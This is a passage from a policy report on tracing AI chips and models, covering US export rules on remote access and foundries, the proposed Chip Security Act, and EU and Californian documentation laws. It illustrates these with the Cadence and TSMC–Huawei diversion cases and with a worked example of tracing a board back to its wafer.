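| A Malaysian reseller rents all of them for a Chinese AI lab | Yes, because indirect access counts |
| A Chinese retailer rents all of them to recommend products to shoppers | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |

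The chips have the same serial numbers and address in every row, so a perfect location check would give the same result each time, as would an inspector's count of the chips in the racks. Location checks could still reveal that the operator had moved chips to China or to an undeclared site, but they cannot show who has logged in.

To comply, a cloud provider has to know where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and whether the customer will pass the computing power to others. It has to add up what such customers use across linked sites. If it relies on the recommender exemption, it also has to know what the customer is running. BIS requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau.

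The evidence for all this is in corporate registers, rental contracts, bills and usage logs. Most of those records belong to the operator or its customer, who both have something to lose if the records look bad. The evidence is probably weakest on ownership. Even C4ADS could not say for certain whether Megaspeed's owners had ties to China, and a cloud provider's sales office will often have less information. The wide definition of knowledge helps BIS here, because a provider can't escape liability by avoiding questions about an obvious shell company. But a provider that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies may well have complied with the law, even if a Chinese lab used its service to train a model.

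The legality of earlier data-center arrangements with Chinese customers is also in dispute. BIS addressed it in the rule, in statements that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable." Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to contest those statements.

### The Chip Security Act

All the duties described so far depend on people telling the truth in documents. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced as companion bills in May 2025, would add a check on the chips themselves. The original text required exporters to fit advanced chips with mechanisms that verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version, 42–0, in March 2026.

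Under the committee's text, exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern." The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) counts about four options, including ping-based location verification and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. The Commerce Department chooses, and any one option is enough, so the bill could become law without any chip ever having to respond to a signal from a server. The text also bars the government from requiring kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely.

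Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, compares the committee's deadlines with those of the 2025 bill:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up the duty to report diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
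| Require the stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" do so | Commerce "may" do so, within 2 years of the assessment |

If Congress passed the committee's text in December 2026, the basic mechanism could arrive as late as December 2027, and stronger ones as late as December 2030, if at all. Rehman assumes that lobbying by the chip industry caused the delay. A more innocent explanation is that the basic mechanism must use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and it is disputed whether the available ones work well enough.

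Rehman's other objection, that the audits need not be random or unannounced, has more evidence behind it. The text calls only for "periodic" audits, so Commerce could order surprise visits but would not have to. Owners who could predict an audit would have time to move or disguise equipment, which is roughly what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

The clause would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has not been illegally diverted. Signs of tampering or attempted tampering would also have to be reported. A missing response from a chip could therefore be reportable, whereas current rules let a seller carry on if it hears nothing bad about the chip. This would remove much of the incentive to avoid finding out about diversion, but it would also produce many reports about broken equipment. The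 clause leaves the details, including who must file the report, to a later BIS rule.

Rehman reads Section 6(c) of the committee's text as allowing Commerce to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. This chip registry would be optional, but Rehman wants it to be compulsory, partly because its records could later help verify a treaty.

Even a strict version of the act would test only for physical diversion to a destination of concern. A chip that stayed in Singapore while a Chinese company rented it would pass. Another 2025 bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would address this by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that gives BIS its powers.

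The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Rehman wrote on November 18, 2026, that negotiators were considering it for the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes, and expected a final text in December. The Washington Sun reported on December 3 that Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for that bill. The March text is therefore the latest version that details the duties, and negotiators may still change it or leave it out of the defense bill.

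### Malaysia and Singapore

American law applies to chips in Malaysia and Singapore, but American officials need local help to seize them or question their owners. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. This creates a Malaysian record of chips leaving the country, the point at which American records tend to end. The permit requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia for foreign customers to use.

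Singapore's best-known case, over the $390 million of servers, relies on ordinary fraud law. After the remote access rule came out, a government spokesperson said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to violate other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). This policy statement creates no duty to report where chips are. The government was still studying the details of the American rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

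Both governments have a reason to do more, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the November rule that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

### Rules that nobody had to follow

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

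In between, the text stayed in the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which as late as August 2026 still contained conditions for large approved data center operators. These operators had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another under their authorization, and before building in a country they had not previously declared. Those from a short list of favored countries could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that list. Anyone who read the regulations that summer could easily have concluded that BIS was receiving reports of chips moving across borders.

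The remote access rule is in force but too new to have left much of a record. Compliance would show up in license applications, canceled contracts and, eventually, penalties. A data center that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold can continue without a license for 90 days, until February 17, 2027.

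## Legal texts on documenting AI software, training data and models

The rules for software, training data and models deal mainly with what went into them, whereas export rules deal mainly with who holds and uses a chip. The most detailed rules on software, training data and models are European. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers the security of software and connected devices, and the AI Act (2024) covers models. In the United States, California's AB 2013 covers training data, while the federal government acts mostly through its purchasing contracts.

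| Document | Who writes it | Who gets it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Product manufacturer | Authorities and affected users | September 11, 2026 |
| Software bill of materials (Cyber Resilience Act) | Product manufacturer | Authorities, on request | December 11, 2027 |
| Technical documentation of a model (AI Act) | Model developer | Authorities, on request | August 2, 2025 |
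| Information for companies that build on a model (AI Act) | Model developer | Those companies | August 2, 2025 |
| Summary of training content (AI Act) | Model developer | Everyone | August 2, 2025 |
| Description of training datasets (AB 2013) | Developer, including one that fine-tunes | Everyone | January 1, 2026 |
| Security attestation or software bill of materials (US purchasing) | Software producer | A federal agency that asks for it | No uniform rule since January 2026 |

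Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to produce the three AI Act documents.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The act applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially in the EU. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells the product under its own name, even if another firm wrote the code.

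From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies," meaning the components the manufacturer chose directly. This is a low minimum for AI software. A product built on all 48 open-source projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied could meet it with 48 entries, although those projects depend on more than 11,000 other packages. Manufacturers must still deal with vulnerabilities in every component, listed or not, so they have a good reason to list more.

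The manufacturer keeps the SBOM in a technical file for at least ten years. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can request the SBOM when they need it to check compliance. Customers have no right to see it, so a hospital that wants to know whether its new diagnostic software contains a compromised library has to ask the manufacturer, which may refuse.

The act also contains a limited chain-of-custody rule. For ten years, companies must be able to tell the authorities who supplied them with a product and, where they have the information, which businesses they supplied it to. Each company knows only its direct suppliers and customers, so an investigator would have to trace a product from one company to the next. By comparison, BIS requires exporters to keep their records for only five years.

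Reporting started earlier, on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their product that they learn an attacker is exploiting, and any severe security incident. They file through a single online platform, which went live that month, as Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported. The reports reach a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

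- An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem.
- A fuller notification, with a first assessment, is due within 72 hours.
- For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer must also warn affected users. Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code into a product, so a company that shipped something like the poisoned LiteLLM release would probably have to report it. But the deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, and a company with no component list may take a long time to discover that it shipped the library. The reporting duty began 15 months before the SBOM duty.

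Fines for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline alone.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, but the SBOM duty applies to a product first sold before December 11, 2027, only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance the European Commission adopted in July, explains that software enters the market when the manufacturer first offers a version, and that later downloads do not count as new entries. A program released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without an SBOM if its updates were minor.

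The act mostly excludes software that runs on a computer other than the user's. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the act covers an app that a user installs on a phone but not a web application. A chatbot that people use through a website is outside the act for the same reason. However, the act does cover remote processing that the manufacturer developed and that its product needs in order to work. If a translation app sends text to its maker's own servers, the act covers the software on those servers. If the app sends the text to another company's model, that company's cloud service is generally outside the act.

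It is also unclear whether a model belongs in an SBOM. The act defines software as computer code. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), describes code as instructions written in machine code or a programming language. A weight file consists of numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not list the model, even if the model is the main thing it is selling. The manufacturer's security risk assessment would still have to address the model, because the assessment covers the whole product. The Commission has left the overlap with the AI Act to possible later guidance.

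### Open-source software

Someone who publishes free code on a public repository is not placing it on the market and does not need an SBOM. That changes if the publisher charges for the software, uses it to make money from other services, or demands personal data for purposes such as advertising. Selling support separately does not change this, according to Orrick, and neither does accepting ordinary donations. Volunteers who contribute code without controlling its releases have no duties. A site that only hosts the files does not become a distributor, and this exemption probably covers most of what Hugging Face does.

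Foundations and companies that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use count as "stewards." They must write a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, but they face no fines for failing to do so.

The heavier duties therefore fall on companies that put free code into products they sell. These companies must vet each outside component, for example by checking its security update history, searching public vulnerability databases or running tests. If they find a flaw, they must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix they have written. Most other documentation duties require companies to pass information toward the customer instead.

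### The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. As a rule of thumb, guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of such models to write three documents and adopt a copyright policy.

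The technical documentation is for national authorities and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. It covers the model's architecture, size, license, training process, and computing and energy use. It also covers the type and provenance of the training data, and how the developer obtained and selected it.

Companies that build on the model get a shorter document about its capabilities and limits, technical requirements, license and data. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to answer these companies' requests for further information within 14 days and to keep the documentation for ten years.

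The public summary of training content follows a Commission template. Developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper might learn that a developer scraped its site, but not which articles ended up in the training data. The summary is more useful for tracing whole datasets. A developer that trained a large new image model on a collection like LAION-5B would probably have to name it, which would help if someone later found illegal images in the collection.

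Developers of open models are exempt from the first two documents if their license allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, and if they publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Every developer has to publish the summary.

The EU has since amended the act. The amending regulation was published on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, until December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys, it postponed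 them until August 2, 2028. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the delay to the fact that the standards companies would need were not ready.

The amendment did not postpone the requirements for the three documents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

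### American purchasing rules and California's AB 2013

Federal software purchasing rules grew out of a 2021 executive order that followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software update used by several federal agencies. From 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to secure development practices. Agencies could also demand a software bill of materials (SBOM).

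In January 2025, President Biden tried to strengthen the attestation requirement with an executive order that would have made contractors send their attestations and supporting evidence to a central office, so that officials could check them. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, and in January 2026 OMB memo M-26-05 withdrew the common attestation requirement as well. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set requirements according to risk. They may still use the old form, or write a contract that entitles them to an SBOM on request, but they don't have to do either.

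A December 2025 OMB memo on "unbiased AI" requires agencies that buy a language model to ask for an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, which is a short description of how the developer built and tested the system. The memo is meant to check for political bias, and it does not require a list of components or of the data's sources.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a description of their training datasets, including for systems released as far back as 2022. The description must give the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material, and when it was collected and first used. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own. The developer xAI sued in December 2025, arguing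 that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law.

AB 2013 goes further than the AI Act in treating fine-tuning as a modification that can require a new description, however little computation it took.

### Export control of model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American rule to list model weights as a controlled export. It would have required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for published weights and for companies from allied countries. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. No company had to apply for a weights license under it, so there is no evidence of how well such a control works.

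Nothing as broad has replaced it. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would ban all exports of AI technology to China, while the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish their weights. The closest measure in force is a condition on H200 sales to China that limits who may receive weights trained on those chips. Because the condition depends on which chips produced the weights, it would not apply to a model trained in California and sent to Shanghai.

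### A worked case

Suppose a Dutch company makes repair software for garages. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on repair manuals and builds it into a program that runs on the customer's computer. Sales start in January 2028.

The company first needs to know whether fine-tuning has made it a model developer under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines say that it has if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens and the Dutch company used 100 million:

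- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸

The fine-tuning is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold, so the company has no duty to document the model or publish a summary of its own training data. If the original developer's license had clearly excluded the EU, the guidelines would treat the Dutch company as the model's developer despite the small amount of fine-tuning. The company is still the manufacturer of the product under the Cyber Resilience Act and the provider of an AI system under the AI Act.

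It needs to obtain:

- the model's license and the developer's public training summary
- the developer's information for companies that build on the model, unless the open-model exemption applies
- evidence that it has checked the security of each outside component
- security information from the makers of any commercial components
- the names and addresses of its commercial suppliers, which it keeps for ten years

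Under the second item, a developer whose license restricts commercial use does not qualify for the exemption and must give the Dutch company a description of the model. Oddly, a developer with a fully open license may have to provide only the public summary.

The company then has to produce or pass on:

- to customers: instructions, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, the end date of security support, and a declaration that the product meets EU rules
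- to authorities on request: the risk assessment, test reports, SBOM and the rest of the technical file
- to authorities and users when something goes wrong: the vulnerability and incident reports
- to the maintainers of a faulty component: notice of the flaw and any fix

The program must also mark the text it generates as artificial in a machine-readable way. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty applies immediately to systems that entered the market on or after August 2, 2026, while older systems had until December 2 to comply.

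A hiring tool built the same way would be a high-risk system, and the company would have to document for regulators where its training data came from. It could probably provide little about the original model beyond what the developer had published. If the company sold the garage program to the public in California, it would have to post a description of the repair manuals, which nobody in Europe could demand to see under the rules above.

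### Links that none of these laws covers

Most changes that turn one model into another leave no legal record. Developers who fill in the Commission's template are asked to name the model they started from, but a company that stays below the one-third threshold does not have to fill it in. Nearly all the fine-tuned, merged and quantized models on Hugging Face probably fall below that threshold. This is partly why there are methods for working out from a model's weights which models it was derived from.

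Suppliers of training data have no duty under these laws to document it for the developer. Data brokers, labeling firms and volunteers who assemble free datasets can all pass on data without saying where it came from. The developer must then describe data it may know very little about.

The laws also do not require the documents to identify the exact files they describe. An SBOM may leave out the weights, and the AI Act does not require a hash of them, although the form that accompanies the voluntary code suggests giving one. Without a hash, a customer cannot be sure that the model in a product is the one documented. For a hosted model, the customer receives no file to check and has no right to be told which software components the service runs on.

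Nobody has to keep a list of who holds a published model. The Cyber Resilience Act's ten-year record covers commercial suppliers and business customers, not people who download free files. A developer that withdrew a model because of illegal training data would have no legal duty to find existing copies.

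## Industry records from chip design to disposal

Chipmakers kept detailed records long before AI exports became a concern, because a factory that ruins a batch of wafers has to find out which machine was at fault, and a company that offers a warranty has to know whether it sold the broken part. For most of a chip's manufacture, these records go well beyond what any export rule requires. However, they are split among half a dozen companies, and each company records only what its own business needs.

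### Design software and the Cadence case

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip's billions of transistors and simulate whether the design will work. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market. The vendor typically issues a key for one computer at the customer's site, called the license server. This server lets a fixed number of engineers run the tool at once and logs who ran it and when. The vendor has the account details, the download history and a list of the keys it issued, but the usage log stays with the customer.

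Before a sale, the vendor checks the customer's name against government lists. The main one is BIS's Entity List. Exporters need a license to supply American goods or software to the organizations on it.

In late May 2025, BIS told the three vendors that they needed licenses to send design software to China. Synopsys halted sales there. BIS withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal, and the vendors restored access. A vendor can withhold new keys, updates and support immediately, but a key already on a customer's server generally works until it expires.

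Later that July, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because of its supercomputers. In the five years after that listing, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied the university with $45.3 million of hardware, software and reusable chip designs through an account in the name of "Central South CAD Center." BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* says that the account's address, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but that the university's campus had a 54 Deya Road.

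Other departments at Cadence had much better information. Engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate, and the subsidiary addressed training invitations to the university's School of Computer. The credit staff had reviewed the customer since 2011 without ever obtaining its financial information, and one manager said there was "literally nothing about them in English." In January 2019, Cadence asked the customer for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved.

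Some employees also hid what they knew. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes a 2015 email in which the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. Cadence's American lawyers connected the account to the university in September 2020, after a rule change led them to check customers more thoroughly. Comparing the account's address with the engineers' work orders probably would have helped, but screening the account's name would not have, because BIS did not list that name as an alias until 2022.

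Because of gaps in Cadence's systems, Huawei and two chipmakers, China's SMIC and Russia's Mikron, could still download software after BIS had listed them, but Cadence did not give them the keys needed to run most of it. A download log therefore shows who obtained a copy, while the list of keys issued is better evidence of who could run the software. The settlement requires Cadence to audit its export compliance twice, including its recordkeeping, and send BIS the first results by March 2027.

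### From design file to finished board

The designer sends the finished layout to a foundry, which makes masks from it. These stencils are used to project each layer of the circuit onto silicon. The foundry can see every shape in the layout but may not know what the chip is for. Contracts can bar it from analyzing the file, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Even without such a bar, a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file.

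Inside the factory, production-control software, known as a manufacturing execution system, follows each wafer. A wafer is a silicon disc, usually 300 millimeters across, that carries a laser-marked code and travels in a lot of up to 25. The software records which machine processed it, with which settings and when, through hundreds of steps over several months. The industry association SEMI publishes voluntary standards for much of this:

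| SEMI standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| T7 | A two-dimensional code on the back of a wafer |
| E90 | How machines report a wafer's movements to the factory's computers |
| E142 | Maps of the dies on a wafer, with their positions and test results |
| T20 | Codes that let a buyer check with a service whether a part is authentic |
| T23 | Tracing a single device through the supply chain |

A die is the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip. About 60 dies the size of NVIDIA's H100 fit on a wafer. The dies have no printed serial numbers at this stage, so each is identified by its lot, wafer, column and row. Many designers have the test machine write this position into tiny fuses on the die, where it can still be read after the wafer is cut up. Otherwise, tracing a die back to its position depends on the log of the machine that picked up the loose dies.

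A packaging company then joins the processor die to its memory stacks, which are made of dies cut from a memory maker's wafers. The company marks the package with a part number, a date code and often a two-dimensional code. Chip companies used to protect a production run by having employees follow it and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering calls this method "completely unwieldy" when a package contains dies from several sources.

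A chip's final test partly determines which product it becomes. NVIDIA has used the same die design for the H100 and the H20, a slower chip it made for China, so a wafer record alone cannot show whether a chip needed an export license.

A board manufacturer mounts the package on a board and links the package's code to the board's serial number. NVIDIA's management software can read that serial number and a separate permanent identifier for the processor. The server builder then records which boards went into which server.

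In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, published a first draft of *Supply Chain Traceability: Manufacturing Meta-Framework*, which proposes a voluntary framework for connecting records like these across companies. Each event, such as making, shipping or receiving a part, would produce a record with a cryptographic link to earlier ones. The companies in an industry would keep the records in repositories they trust, and an authorized person could follow the links back. The links would reveal later changes to a record, but not whether it was true when someone wrote it.

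### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

American export controls have prevented Huawei from buying advanced chips from TSMC since 2020. In October 2024, news emerged that TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, had found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer.

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo denied any direct business with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to clear itself. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. That April, two unnamed sources told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

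Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design, as reported in heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Huawei allegedly obtained a smaller number, more than two million, through front companies. Both figures are for dies, not finished processors. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's later 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. Three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million 910Cs.

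About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so three million would have taken at least 37,000 wafers. TSMC's production software would have tracked every wafer, and its records may have been entirely accurate. Tracing failed after the dies left TSMC for a customer that was, on paper, separate from Huawei. How they got from that customer to Huawei is still not public.

Someone made the discovery by opening a finished processor and recognizing the die. TSMC may have had a chance to notice earlier, because Sophgo's chip reportedly resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the ban. TSMC probably still had both chips' layouts, although its contracts may have kept it from comparing them.

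### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that relies less on what customers tell a foundry. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer process or anything more advanced, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-center chip. The exporter then needs whatever license such a chip would require, unless one of these conditions applies:

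- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized."
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries and Macau, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The original lists named 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, and 24 packaging companies. Designers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau cannot get approval, so a Chinese designer must rely on the transistor count or a license.

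Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter, then adds up the dies in the package. TSMC's 7-nanometer process can fit roughly 90 million:

665 mm² × 90 million per mm² ≈ 60 billion transistors

A single die of the size in Huawei's 910C is therefore at twice the limit, and any die larger than about 333 square millimeters made on this process would exceed it. The method overestimates transistor counts because no designer fills the whole die at maximum density. For example, the formula gives 74 billion transistors for NVIDIA's A100, which has about 54 billion. For BIS, overestimating is safer than underestimating, and a foundry knows both inputs without having to trust its customer. BIS previously treated 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory as a warning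 sign, but later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance level.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders if TSMC had applied it, but it is weaker against a front company in a trusted country. A designer can count as authorized if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a listed allied country, has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and gives the foundry certain information about itself. The foundry has to vet that information but could still miss false information about who owns the company. These conditions were due to tighten in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer has to have applied for approval and is authorized for only 180 days.

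Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the presumed or confirmed data-center chips they make for authorized designers. Under BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025), each report must include the designer's contact details, a completed know-your-customer form, product names, any known model numbers and the quantity sold, but not serial numbers or wafer codes. The reports do not have to cover designers that BIS has approved, so they give BIS information about less familiar designers but very little about NVIDIA's chips, which are involved in most of the known smuggling cases.

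It is not clear how strictly BIS has enforced the rule. In August 2026, a House member called on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. BIS tightened foundries' duties again in the November remote access rule. Days later, Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had paused shipments while designers proved that their chips complied. The new controls could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars, because the presumption starts at processes more than a decade old.

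### Repair, resale and scrapping

The manufacturer's records describe a server as it left the factory, so they start to go out of date once an operator replaces a part.

| Event | What usually stays the same | What changes or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces a faulty board | Server serial number and rack position | Board serial number and processor identifier |
| A workshop moves a processor to another board | Processor identifier and package marking | Board serial number |
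| The owner resells a server | Serial numbers of the server and its boards | Owner's name and inventory tag |
| A refurbisher builds a server from used parts | Serial numbers of the reused boards | The original parts list, and sometimes the labels |
| A recycler shreds a board | Nothing on the board | Every identifier, unless someone recorded it first |

At the 0.45% annual replacement rate in the Illinois study, an operator with 100,000 processors would replace about 450 a year. After four years, a list of serial numbers made on delivery would be wrong for about 1,800 processors. The manufacturer may also repair a returned board and send it to another customer, so a board sold to a company in Frankfurt could legitimately turn up in Osaka. An inspector who finds an unexpected serial number needs the repair history before drawing any conclusion.

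Warranty repairs can also help an investigator, because the customer has to give a serial number and usually an address. This may be the first information the manufacturer has received about the board in years. But the holder of a smuggled board has good reason to use an independent workshop. The manufacturer may have no record of a resale either, because the seller normally doesn't have to report it.

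Records of scrapping are best for equipment that stores data. NIST's guidelines on erasing storage media include a sample certificate with the maker, model and serial number of each device. Maarten Bron of Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that data centers often erase a drive by deleting its encryption key. An AI processor's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an owner has less reason to document the destruction of each board. A recycler may record only the number or weight of the boards it received.

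### Counterfeit and relabeled parts

Sellers of counterfeit parts take advantage of these gaps. They may clean up a used chip and sell it as new, relabel a slow chip as a faster model, or sell parts that failed the factory's tests. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had bought 16 electronic parts from online sellers to test the market for military components, and that none was genuine. Investigators had invented the part numbers for some of the orders, and sellers still supplied parts marked with those numbers.

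A printed marking is therefore weak evidence by itself. A laboratory can X-ray the package or open it and compare the die with a genuine one, much as TechInsights did with the Ascend. Opening a package normally ruins the chip, so buyers can open only samples. A cryptographic key in the chip lets buyers test it without destroying it. Infineon's customers also must get a certificate online before they can take over a chip's security settings. They can then check its memory for anything that should not be there.

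These defenses work because the buyer wants to know the truth. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who receives a diverted system does not care much about traceability and is happy to use the chip in a private data center. Such a buyer may accept a genuine chip with no papers. An authenticity check would confirm that the chip is real but not that the buyer was allowed to have it.

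### Tracing one board to its wafer

Suppose a data center in Frankfurt has an H100 board that keeps failing, and its operator wants to know which wafer the processor came from. With invented identifiers, the links would look like this:

| Link | Record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Rack 14, server 3 → board 1650441 | Equipment database | Data center operator |
| Board 1650441 → server S7720, as shipped | Build record | Server builder |
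| Board 1650441 → package P90318 | Board assembly log | Board manufacturer, NVIDIA |
| Package P90318 → die at column 5, row 3 of wafer 12, lot K4417 | Packaging log or fuse reading | Packaging company, NVIDIA |
| Wafer 12, lot K4417 → machines, settings and dates | Production-control software | TSMC |
| Lot K4417 → mask set and design version | Design handover records | TSMC, NVIDIA |

The server builder's record shows whether the board is still in the server it was sold in, but it is not needed to trace the chip back to its wafer. The H100 also has five active memory stacks, each with its own chain of records that ends at the memory maker.

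If the packaging log were missing and the fuses unreadable, the lot number on the package might still narrow the search to 25 wafers, or about 1,500 dies. That would be enough to investigate a manufacturing fault, but not to prove that this board contained a particular die.

The operator can complete only the first row by itself. NVIDIA is in the best position to complete the others, because it buys from both the foundry and the board manufacturer. NVIDIA would probably just replace the board and keep the wafer data for its own engineers.

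### Why nobody sees the whole chain

Complete records could show that a processor is genuine, when and where it was made, which customer first bought it and which other boards share its defects. They could also show that two boards had the same serial number, or that a board sold to one company had come back for repair from another. They would show a board's current location only if its holder reported it.

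The companies have strong reasons not to combine their records. A wafer map shows what share of a designer's chips work, which a rival could use to estimate the designer's costs. Production logs contain the foundry's manufacturing methods, and shipment records identify customers and quantities. TSMC makes chips for both NVIDIA and AMD, and neither would want the other to see its data. NIST's approach of linking records without publishing them could reduce this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on who may follow the links.

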